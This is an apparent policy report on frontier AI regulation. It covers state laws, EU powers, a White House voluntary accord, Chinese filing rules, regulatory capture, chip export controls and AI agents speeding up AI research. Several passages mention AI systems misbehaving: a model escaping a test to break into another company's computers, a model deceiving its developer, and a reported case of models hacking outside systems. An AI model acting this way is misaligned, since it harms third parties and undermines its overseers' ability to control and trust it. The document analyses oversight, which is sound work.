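Both laws also cover models that a company has not released. Large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to a new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York.

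The duty to report incidents is narrow. A developer must report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury. If a model escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the developer must report it only if the damage is catastrophic or the model deceived the developer in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. A state could therefore miss the near-disasters it might learn most from, even if it followed every report it received.

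The EU requires more of developers. According to European Commission guidance, once a developer knows that a model in development will be among the most advanced, it must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the model's risks. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office can commission independent evaluations that include access to source code. The office can also order corrective measures, up to withdrawing a model from the European market.

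SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a frontier model. It doesn't require a connection to California, so as written it covers a company in Hangzhou. In practice, a California court needs the company to have some connection to the state. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have one because their headquarters are there.

New York has fewer frontier researchers, and its legislature wrote the required connection to the state into the law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that this clause may protect the RAISE Act from a challenge under the Dormant Commerce Clause, which courts use to limit state laws that burden trade between states. The doctrine leaves states considerable room to regulate products sold within their borders. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from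 pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers elsewhere raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat.

A developer would have to escape each law in a different way. To avoid SB 53, it could keep its training below 10²⁶ operations. Critics of an earlier Californian bill with a computation threshold objected that more efficient training might let dangerous smaller models fall below it (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). SB 53 partly addresses this by counting later fine-tuning towards the total. It also counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large developer cannot pass as a small one by placing its model in a subsidiary. A developer that exceeded the computation threshold would have to leave California, stop doing business there and argue that the state no longer had authority over it.

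To avoid the RAISE Act, a developer must keep the model out of New York, with no staff working on it, no servers and no customers there. It can avoid the EU's rules by giving up European sales of that model alone. A developer could therefore keep its most capable model for its own engineers and sell Europeans a weaker one. The EU's rules largely don't cover purely internal use, which is the main gap in rules triggered by sales. SB 53 does cover such a model, because the people using it work for a company that California can regulate.

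### Are companies already following the strictest rule?

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law in mid-2026, and it went further than the others by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. No leading frontier developer has its headquarters in Illinois. But an audit done for Illinois covers how a San Francisco company manages its risks everywhere, because the company cannot have one safety plan for Chicago and another for Los Angeles. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard for similar reasons, and OpenAI has endorsed the state laws as the basis of a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

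This looks like a California effect originating in Illinois, which suggests that a jurisdiction can set the standard without hosting developers. It is weaker evidence that a jurisdiction can make developers do what they don't want to do. According to SB 53, the major developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, though not all did so consistently. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also signed the EU's code of practice before the Commission could fine anyone. A rule requiring companies to delay a valuable model would show much more clearly whether they follow the strictest jurisdiction's rules or work around them.

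### A developer in California, Texas and Europe

A hypothetical developer has its headquarters and researchers in San Francisco, a data centre in Texas and customers in Europe. It has trained a model above both thresholds and earns $20 billion a year.

The European Commission has the most explicit right to documents. It can order the developer to hand over records and to give the Commission's evaluators access to the model. California receives the published plan, the release report and the quarterly summaries. The developer may redact trade secrets from what it publishes. It must keep the unredacted version for five years, but SB 53 does not expressly entitle the state to see that version. To obtain it, California's attorney general would have to use his general power to subpoena documents during an investigation.

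California is better placed to question staff because the same subpoena power covers witnesses and the researchers live within reach of its courts. SB 53 also bars developers from punishing employees who work on catastrophic risk if they tell the attorney general about a serious danger, and from using contracts to silence them. The RAISE Act has no comparable protection. The European Commission has a secure channel through which people who work with AI developers can report violations, but it cannot compel a researcher in San Francisco to answer questions. It can question the company, which has a strong incentive to reply.

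That incentive is the fine, which the Commission could set at up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or $600 million for this developer. California's attorney general could ask a court for up to $1 million per violation, so the state would need at least 600 violations to match that amount. New York could fine the developer only if the developer had some connection to the state, though "in part" is broad wording and one customer in Manhattan might be enough.

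Texas has authority over the data center, its electricity supply and the technicians who work there. It has no frontier AI law like California's, and if it passed one, the developer could train its next model in another state. The technicians could tell an inspector how much power the machines drew, but probably not what the model had learned to do.

Only the European Commission could stop a release, and only in Europe. The developer could still sell the model in America and use it internally. California's SB 53 requires developers to report before or at the time of release, but not to get permission. If California adopted Anthropic's proposal to let courts block risky models, a judge in San Francisco could order the company's directors personally to comply, and those who disobeyed could face penalties for contempt of court. The company would argue that one state may not halt sales in the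 other forty-nine, and it might win. But an order to stop using a model inside its San Francisco offices would be much harder to resist, and the Commission has no equivalent power.

### What a national override would change

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) explains that the order could affect California most, because it had enacted more AI rules than any other state since 2016. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but this one told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. In August 2026 KPMG (2026) considered it unclear which would survive.

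Congress could settle the matter. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would suspend some state laws for three years. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks to the country. One safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

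In early December 2026 no such law was in force, and SB 53 still applied. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) think this could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Any federal standard would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

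The draft targets development, the activity over which California's location gives it the most power. California might still be able to regulate how people sell and use AI within its borders, but Illinois could do the same within its own. Under the draft, California would lose the quarterly summaries about unreleased models, and perhaps SB 53's protection for employees who report dangers. Its courts could still summon the researchers in a fraud or employment case, but not to enforce California's rules on how they build models.

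The federal government would not face California's limits. A federal agency could question the researchers in San Francisco, inspect the data centre in Texas and fine the company wherever it kept its money. A federal law that overrode state law and imposed strong duties of its own would therefore move access to information and people from the state to the national government, and would also cover developers outside California.

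California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both let the state accept an equivalent federal system for reporting incidents in place of its own. Under the RAISE Act, developers would still have to send New York a copy of every report they made to the federal government. SB 53 has no such requirement, so California, which has the most frontier researchers, could end up knowing less about their accidents than New York does.

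Congress cannot pre-empt European law. If Congress suspended the state laws and put little in their place, the most demanding regulator of San Francisco's AI developers would be the EU, nine time zones away from the researchers who could explain their work. The EU could still demand documents, test models and impose large fines, because its powers depend on the developers having European customers. But it could not see models that are not for sale or compel the researchers to testify, as California and the federal government can because the developers are located there.

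## What a host government can see and why it may not act

US federal officials can reach San Francisco's AI researchers far more easily than officials in Brussels can. So far they have mostly used that access to meet the companies and ask them to supervise themselves.

### Six companies at one table

A government can quickly gather the leaders of an industry this concentrated. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six companies met President Trump and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Five of the six have their headquarters in the Bay Area.

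Under the accord, each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. A separate internal team, and then an independent outside auditor, should check that this monitoring works. A committee of independent directors should receive all their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems they find.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed on. By 31 December, each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies promised only to "aim" for the directors' committee to meet by then to review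 compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

All of this is voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it states no consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out. A company could withdraw from the accord without breaking any law, though one that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor might face a deception case from the Federal Trade Commission.

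The accord also does little to inform the government. Each company's auditors report to its own directors, and none of the four layers includes a report to a public authority. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that each company still decides how much its overseers examine. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a finished achievement (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

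American AI companies have made such promises before. Fifteen of them gave President Biden voluntary safety commitments in 2023, and Apple joined the next year, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen on how well their public conduct matched their commitments. The average was 52%, though OpenAI scored 83%, and eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights. The scores are based on published information, so a company that kept good security measures secret would score badly. Amazon and Microsoft made the 2023 commitments but are not among the accord's six signatories.

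The government can examine some models itself under a separate scheme. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes an order that asks companies to show officials powerful new models before the public gets them. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that officials reviewed the plan with just four developers in August and that it allows up to 30 days of testing before release. This scheme is voluntary too, and because it concerns public releases, it may miss a model that a company uses only internally.

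### Recruits and whistleblowers

A government that wants its own AI experts has to recruit where they already work. Britain's AI Security Institute hired its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind in London, and in 2024 it announced an office in San Francisco to recruit there too. The American equivalent hired Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, to lead its safety work. Concentration makes recruiting easier, although Britain's San Francisco office suggests that a government can recruit from a cluster in another country.

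Employees may know about a danger long before a regulator does. On the day the companies signed the accord, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An official who had heard those warnings could have asked about them before the hacking began. California has protected employees who report such dangers since January 2026, but its attorney general's first annual summary of these reports is not due until 2027, so there is little evidence yet on whether employees are making them.

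### What Chinese developers must file

Chinese developers must accept government oversight to serve the public. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), began registering recommendation algorithms in March 2022. Companies had to file within ten working days of launching a service, according to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Rules for generative AI followed in August 2023 and require developers to file before launch. A developer that does not meet this requirement can lose the right to deploy its model, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026).

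According to the vendor Tech Jacks Solutions, companies usually begin with informal talks at the provincial CAC office, although no rule requires this. They then test the model on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. They also need at least 500 prompts that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, so a model cannot pass by refusing everything. The provincial office forwards the application to the central CAC for approval (Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*). The CAC had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*.

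The regulator therefore learns about a model's training data and safety measures. Developers must also disclose their system for managing risk, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). No American federal agency has a comparable right to this information. But the 31 risks are mostly about what a model might say, from discrimination to "violating core socialist values", so a model that was good at breaking into computers could pass all these tests.

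The filing rules also exempt AI that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so a developer can use its most capable model internally without filing it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the rules don't cover AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. A change to the Cybersecurity Law in January 2026 added provisions on AI risk monitoring and safety assessment (*Who Governs the Machine?*, 2026), but they are much less detailed than the filing standards.

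The Communist Party has other ways to learn what developers are doing. The Carnegie Endowment reports that party leaders have invited AI pioneers to high-level meetings. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang in January 2025 and President Xi Jinping a month later. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. Chinese officials may know much more than the filings contain, but outsiders cannot tell how much of that knowledge concerns safety. The meetings also give founders a chance to ask for help.

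On 3 November 2026 China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, announced plans that could fill some of the gaps. Its official Wang Ruomeng promised faster work on a comprehensive AI law and safety standards for a system's whole life cycle, according to *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (周, 2026). Developers would have to disclose risks promptly and report accidents and vulnerabilities. If these duties covered models in development, officials would get information that the filing system does not now collect.

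Wang also promised transition periods, lower compliance costs and "sandboxes", where companies can test products under relaxed rules. A comprehensive AI law has been in the government's legislative plan since 2023, and in July the commission had already promised to speed it up, in a statement that praised DeepSeek and another developer, Moonshot, for their new models (钛媒体's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*). In November China still had no unified AI law, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

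### How governments come to depend on the industry

Both host governments want a strong AI industry, which makes them reluctant to restrain it. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 tells federal agencies to work "collaboratively" with companies to protect computer systems and build up American AI, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). The White House's proposed framework for national legislation would create no new regulator and would override state AI laws (AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026). In China, several local governments subsidize companies that register their algorithms successfully. The subsidies encourage developers to comply but also give officials a reason to want many approvals.

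A government that depends on its technology companies can still act against them. In April 2021 Chinese regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market position. In early 2026 the US Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A government can evidently punish one company while it can still buy from others. But the Defense Department was objecting to a company's restrictions, and China eased its campaign against technology firms when economic growth slowed.

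China's 2023 rules for generative AI show how economic aims can change a regulation. In April, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published a draft under its own name that would have made companies responsible for the accuracy of their training data and set specific fines. Companies and scholars criticised the draft, and seven agencies, including the planning commission, issued the final version in July. They instead asked companies to take measures to improve their data, dropped the specific fines and added the exemption for AI that is not offered to the public.

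### Evidence of capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is meant to supervise. It is hard to prove, because an official who sincerely thinks that light rules are best will make the same decisions as one the industry has won over. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss proposed that anyone alleging capture should say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry intended and helped cause the shift.

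There is plenty of evidence that AI companies try to influence policy. OpenAI's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, is one of the main backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates who favour light regulation. The fund started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. At the G7 summit in 2026, AI executives presented their own plan for sharing oversight with governments, according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026).

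These records show effort, which is only part of Carpenter and Moss's test. Companies also spend against each other. In 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. When the industry is divided, a regulator can learn from one company what another would prefer to hide.

Movement of staff between industry and government is another possible route to capture. Stan names five officials at the December meeting about the accord, and three of them came from Bay Area technology companies or investors. Emil Michael was an executive at Uber, Scott Kupor was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios worked at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. People with this background know whom to call and what to ask, but they may also return to the industry.

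Research on other agencies has linked the prospect of a job in industry to both leniency and toughness. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that patent quality suffered. But when Ed deHaan and colleagues traced 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, they found that the prospect of a private job generally went with tougher enforcement, perhaps because lawyers wanted to show future employers their skill. Some lawyers based in Washington seemed to go easier on defendants, however. Staff at an AI regulator might feel more pressure to be lenient than staff at either agency, because only a few companies hire people to train frontier models, while a securities lawyer who offends one firm can apply to hundreds of others.

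### Two Californian bills

California is the best test. Scott Wiener, a senator who represented San Francisco, wrote two AI safety bills, and the same governor vetoed one and signed the other.

Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, would originally have created a state division to oversee frontier models and let the attorney general sue over unsafe practices before they hurt anyone. In August 2024 he dropped the division and narrowed the power to sue, largely as Anthropic had asked. Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. The legislature passed it by a wide margin. The final version required developers to arrange yearly outside audits, be able to shut a model down, and not release one that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

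Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill and founded an AI company in San Francisco. In June 2025 the group recommended that the state protect whistleblowers and require companies to disclose their safety practices and report accidents, which was more than critics of the industry had reason to expect. Wiener built SB 53 around these recommendations. An early version also required outside audits from 2030, but he removed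 that requirement before the final vote. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after his veto.

SB 53 also applies only to the largest models and uses the same computation threshold as SB 1047, so Newsom's stated objection cannot fully explain why he vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. The bills differed more in what they demanded of companies. SB 53 relies on disclosure and still lets companies decide whether to release their models. A defender of Newsom could reply that a crude threshold does less harm when the duties attached to it are light. Newsom may also have learned from the experts.

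By Carpenter and Moss's test, this history supports a claim of strong influence more clearly than one of capture. Companies intended to weaken the bills, and both became weaker. Whether the public interest required the provisions that were lost is much less certain, although developers' later accidents have strengthened the case for outside audits. The industry also failed to stop the legislature from passing either bill. Its success in 2024 depended on one governor's veto. OpenAI's warning that talent would leave the state may have influenced him, but nothing in his message shows that he believed it.

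### Do neighbours think alike?

Officials and engineers who attend the same parties and send their children to the same schools may come to share assumptions without any lobbying. The legal scholar James Kwak called this cultural capture and argued that regulators tend to adopt the views of people they identify with, look up to or know personally. He was writing about finance, but his argument seems to apply well to AI companies that are rich, admired and clustered together.

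SB 1047 does not fit this theory well. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI developers publicly urged Newsom to sign the bill, and Elon Musk supported it. Fei-Fei Li and the start-up investor Y Combinator opposed it. So did Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco in Congress, although Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, represented the same city in the state senate. Working on AI may give people more to disagree about.

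A shared outlook could still limit which proposals are considered. Both sides in California largely accepted that companies would keep building more capable models, and argued about the precautions. Neither bill capped capability or required a licence to train models. But people far from the Bay Area often accept the same assumption, so the California debate would be weak evidence that living there causes it. Better evidence would come from comparing officials' views before and after they moved to the Bay Area with the views of similar officials who didn't move.

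Corporate donations may narrow the debate in ways that personal contact does not. The Brookings Institution disclosed beneath Wheeler's *The empty national AI policy framework* that Google, Amazon and Meta give it money. The article attacks voluntary regulation anyway, so the donations evidently didn't prevent that criticism. They could still affect which questions other researchers study, which is much harder to observe.

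### Depending less on the companies

Outside auditors could tell a government things that its own staff lack the skill or time to discover. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that voluntary promises will also need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Who pays the auditor also matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution, and those auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when they were actually higher. In a two-year experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some plants and paid them from a common fund, while inspectors rechecked a sample of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

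The accord lets each company hire its own auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The signatories could fix much of this without a new law by paying into a shared fund and letting someone else assign the auditors. They would also need to let the auditors publish their findings or send them to the government. With only six companies, this would be fairly easy to organise, but an auditor with so few clients might be afraid to lose even one.

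Public agencies with their own experts reduce dependence more directly, because they can test a model without relying on the company's description of it. Progress in the United States has been uneven. The federal government had hired over 200 people for AI work by July 2024, according to the White House, but many worked on the government's own use of AI. The next administration's job cuts in early 2025 fell heavily on recent hires, who had little legal protection. Federal pay for most technical jobs is capped at about $200,000 a year, far below what a frontier developer pays an experienced researcher. The White House task force adopted its charter only in October 2026 (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), and it still needs the companies' consent to access unreleased models.

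Disclosure duties have gone further, at least in California, where large developers send quarterly risk summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. But that office usually handles wildfires, floods and earthquakes. To judge whether a developer has missed something, it will need staff who understand how companies train frontier models, and it will have to compete with those companies to hire them.

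## Controlling chips, and what changes when AI does the research

A government can count the chips used in a training run even if it cannot hire enough experts to judge the run itself. Frontier developers train their models on thousands of specialised chips at once, and officials can find, measure and withhold those chips far more easily than the skills of the people who use them. The chips also come from different places than the experts do. Almost all leading AI chips are made in Taiwan using Dutch machines, and neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands hosts a frontier developer.

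### Four properties that chips have and people mostly lack

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for compute governance. Chips are physical objects, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are information that their owner can give away and still have. The paper argues that chips are a good point of control because they can be detected and counted, people can be denied access to them, and their supply chain is concentrated.

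Large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. Officials can also quantify them by calculating how many operations a set of chips performs in a given time, which is why California and New York could write a threshold of 10²⁶ operations into their laws. Expertise has no such unit, and two counts of American AI researchers differ sixteenfold because they used different definitions of who qualified. Even a perfect count would give an engineer who can rescue a failing training run the same weight as a colleague who has never seen one. If a dozen engineers join a secret laboratory and stop publishing, they disappear from the statistics, while a large data centre still shows up on satellite images and electricity bills.

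Chips are excludable, meaning that an exporter can keep others from getting them by refusing to ship, whereas nobody can withdraw a method once it is published. Tacit knowledge is partly excludable, since a state could in principle hold some of it back by controlling where researchers travel and whom they work for. But researchers have a right to change jobs, speak and leave the country, which rightly limits such controls in a way that doesn't apply to chips.

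People and chips look most alike on the last property. A few firms dominate chip design, fabrication and lithography, and newcomers cannot quickly copy them. Expertise is concentrated too, with about three quarters of NeurIPS authors working in two countries. However, one of those countries is China, the rival that the United States most wants to restrain. The US government can cut a Chinese developer's supply of chips because the leading suppliers are American or based in friendly countries, but it cannot stop that developer from hiring Tsinghua graduates.

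Sastry and colleagues discuss several ways to govern AI through control of chips, including registers of AI chips, a duty on cloud companies to report large training runs, and hardware that would let a risky run start only if several parties agreed. The last two would apply to a company in San Francisco as much as to one in Hangzhou. They also warn that compute governance could threaten privacy and concentrate power, and that it would miss small specialised models with dangerous abilities. The paper's many contributors disagree about which measures are desirable. So far, governments have focused mostly on deciding which countries get the chips.

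### What the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands can each block

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes how three companies control the tightest bottlenecks in the chip supply chain. Nvidia dominates design, TSMC makes the most advanced chips, and TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML for lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. Nvidia is headquartered in Santa Clara, in the Bay Area, so design is the only one of the three stages near a cluster of frontier AI experts.

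The United States has the most leverage. It licenses Nvidia's exports, and under the foreign direct product rule it also claims authority over goods that foreign companies make with American technology. TSMC's factories in Taiwan use American equipment, so they may need Washington's permission to fill an order from Shanghai. The rule can also reach ASML, whose most advanced machines contain light sources from San Diego.

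The Netherlands has refused since 2019 to license exports of ASML's most advanced type of machine to China, partly because of American pressure, and in 2023 it extended the restriction to some older types. This kind of control works slowly, because withholding a machine reduces the number of chips a country can make years later and does nothing about the chips already in its data centres.

Taiwan could do the most damage in the shortest time, because Nvidia would soon run out of new chips if TSMC stopped making them. In principle, this gives a government with no frontier developers leverage over both host states. But Taiwan depends on American weapons and protection, so a threat to cut off American developers would be hard to believe. It has used its powers as Washington wanted, for example by requiring licences in 2025 for exports to the Chinese chip companies Huawei and SMIC.

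Refusing to supply chips can keep a developer from training a model, but it cannot make the developer test one. To use their control of chips to improve safety practices, the three governments would have to attach conditions to sales, such as access for inspectors. The United States is the most likely to lead such an effort, and it would also have to accept the conditions at home, where most of the customers are.

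### Export controls in late 2026

American policy has changed direction several times. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) traces it from October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began trying to keep Chinese companies from getting the compute they need for frontier models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system and controlled the export of some model weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

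In January 2026 the United States relaxed its chip controls on China as well. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials began reviewing licence applications for Nvidia's H200 and equivalent or weaker chips case by case instead of presuming refusal.

Ten months later the administration tightened them again, with a rule that took effect on 19 November. It mainly restricts remote access. Chinese developers had been able to rent chips they could not import, for example in Malaysia. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides significant compute to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the company's parent is headquartered in one of those places. "Significant" means more than 12 million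 units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic.

That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which went on sale in 2022. Running at 40% of their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, they would take around ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations in California's definition of a frontier model. The limit is far below what a frontier developer uses. Data centre operators cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's work among linked sites. Data centres that already serve such customers at this scale have 90 days to get a licence.

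The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts many sales to American companies operating there. The Commerce Secretary had decided that these countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of passing chips on, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

Concentrated expertise makes such a rule easier to write. Nearly all the developers that worry US officials are headquartered in one country, so the rule can identify them by location without naming them or assessing what each can do. If rivals were spread across thirty countries, including several allies, the same rule would have to restrict most of the world's trade in AI chips.

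Enforcement has been much weaker than the written rules. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. At about 1.5 kilowatts for each H100 and its share of the cooling, that equals roughly a million H100s, which could perform 10²⁶ operations in three days if they worked together. They are surely scattered, because smuggled chips arrive in batches and belong to many owners, while a frontier training run needs a large number in one network. Smugglers' customers also tend to pay more. The controls may still have left Chinese developers with much less compute than they would have bought openly, though enough to train powerful models.

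### How expertise makes up for missing chips

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a model trained on 2,048 chips of a type Nvidia had designed to fall just within the American limits of 2022. The main training took about 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta had used about 31 million for its largest Llama model that year, and V3 did better than that model on most tests. DeepSeek's researchers had found ways to get more from each chip.

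Researchers describe this with the idea of effective compute, E, which is the amount of computation a developer uses in training, C, multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, A:

E = C × A

If export controls cut C by a factor k, the developer recovers once A has grown by the same factor, which takes log₂(k) doublings, or about 2.3 for k = 5. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, so a fivefold cut would take a developer about 19 months to make up. Epoch AI's range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which puts the delay between 12 and 33 months. Its data end in 2023, and progress has probably sped up since.

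The formula shows how long a control delays a developer in reaching a fixed level of capability, but it doesn't account for the rival's progress. If both double their efficiency every eight months, the restricted developer takes 19 months to reach the effective compute its rival had at the start, and by then the rival still has five times as much. To close the gap, the restricted developer must improve faster than its rival. If it doubled its efficiency every six months while its rival took eight, it would catch up after 56 months.

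A government that wants time to prepare for a dangerous ability should therefore care about the 19 months, while one that wants to stay ahead should care about the difference in rates. AI Frontiers similarly says that export controls give the country imposing them time before others catch up, and that what matters is how the country uses that time.

The formula also treats efficiency as if it came from thought alone. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the speed of such progress is proportional to

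L^0.55 × R^0.45

where L is research labour and R is the compute available for research. If export controls cut R by five as well, and the same people keep working, progress slows by a factor of 5^0.45, or about 2.1. The doubling time rises from 8 months to 16.5 and the delay from 19 months to 38. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, seemed to see it this way in 2024, when he said that the ban on advanced chips was a problem for his company and money was not.

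However, a developer under chip controls does not have to discover every improvement itself, because rivals publish some and their former employees bring others. It does need skilled people to make a copied method work, so the more frontier experts a country has, the less a shortage of chips holds it back. Chip controls would therefore probably delay a country without such experts for longer than they delay China.

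### How much research AI systems already do

All of this assumes that people do the work, which is becoming less true. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI estimated how often its own agents completed, without help, the research tasks that staff gave them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

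Researchers may also have learned which tasks to hand over, and the mix of tasks changed, so the figures do not measure the effect of better models alone. The amount of use is easier to interpret. Each day, agents now run for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher, eleven times as much as before. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day, or about $600,000 over a working year. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents.

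OpenAI says the agents still perform unevenly, and researchers complained about the agents' judgement. The researchers said that people had come up with the ideas the study sampled from GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped to produce important insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They examined internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on an index that combines many benchmarks. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration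 to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

The estimate depends on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that adding other developers' models lowers it to 1.4. The index also covers only well-specified tasks. Still, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

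Tadepalli disputes METR's explanation. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and he calculates that this would bring AI's share of the acceleration below half. Unlike METR, he did not see Anthropic's internal figures. He points out that a larger role for research compute strengthens the case for rules that restrict it.

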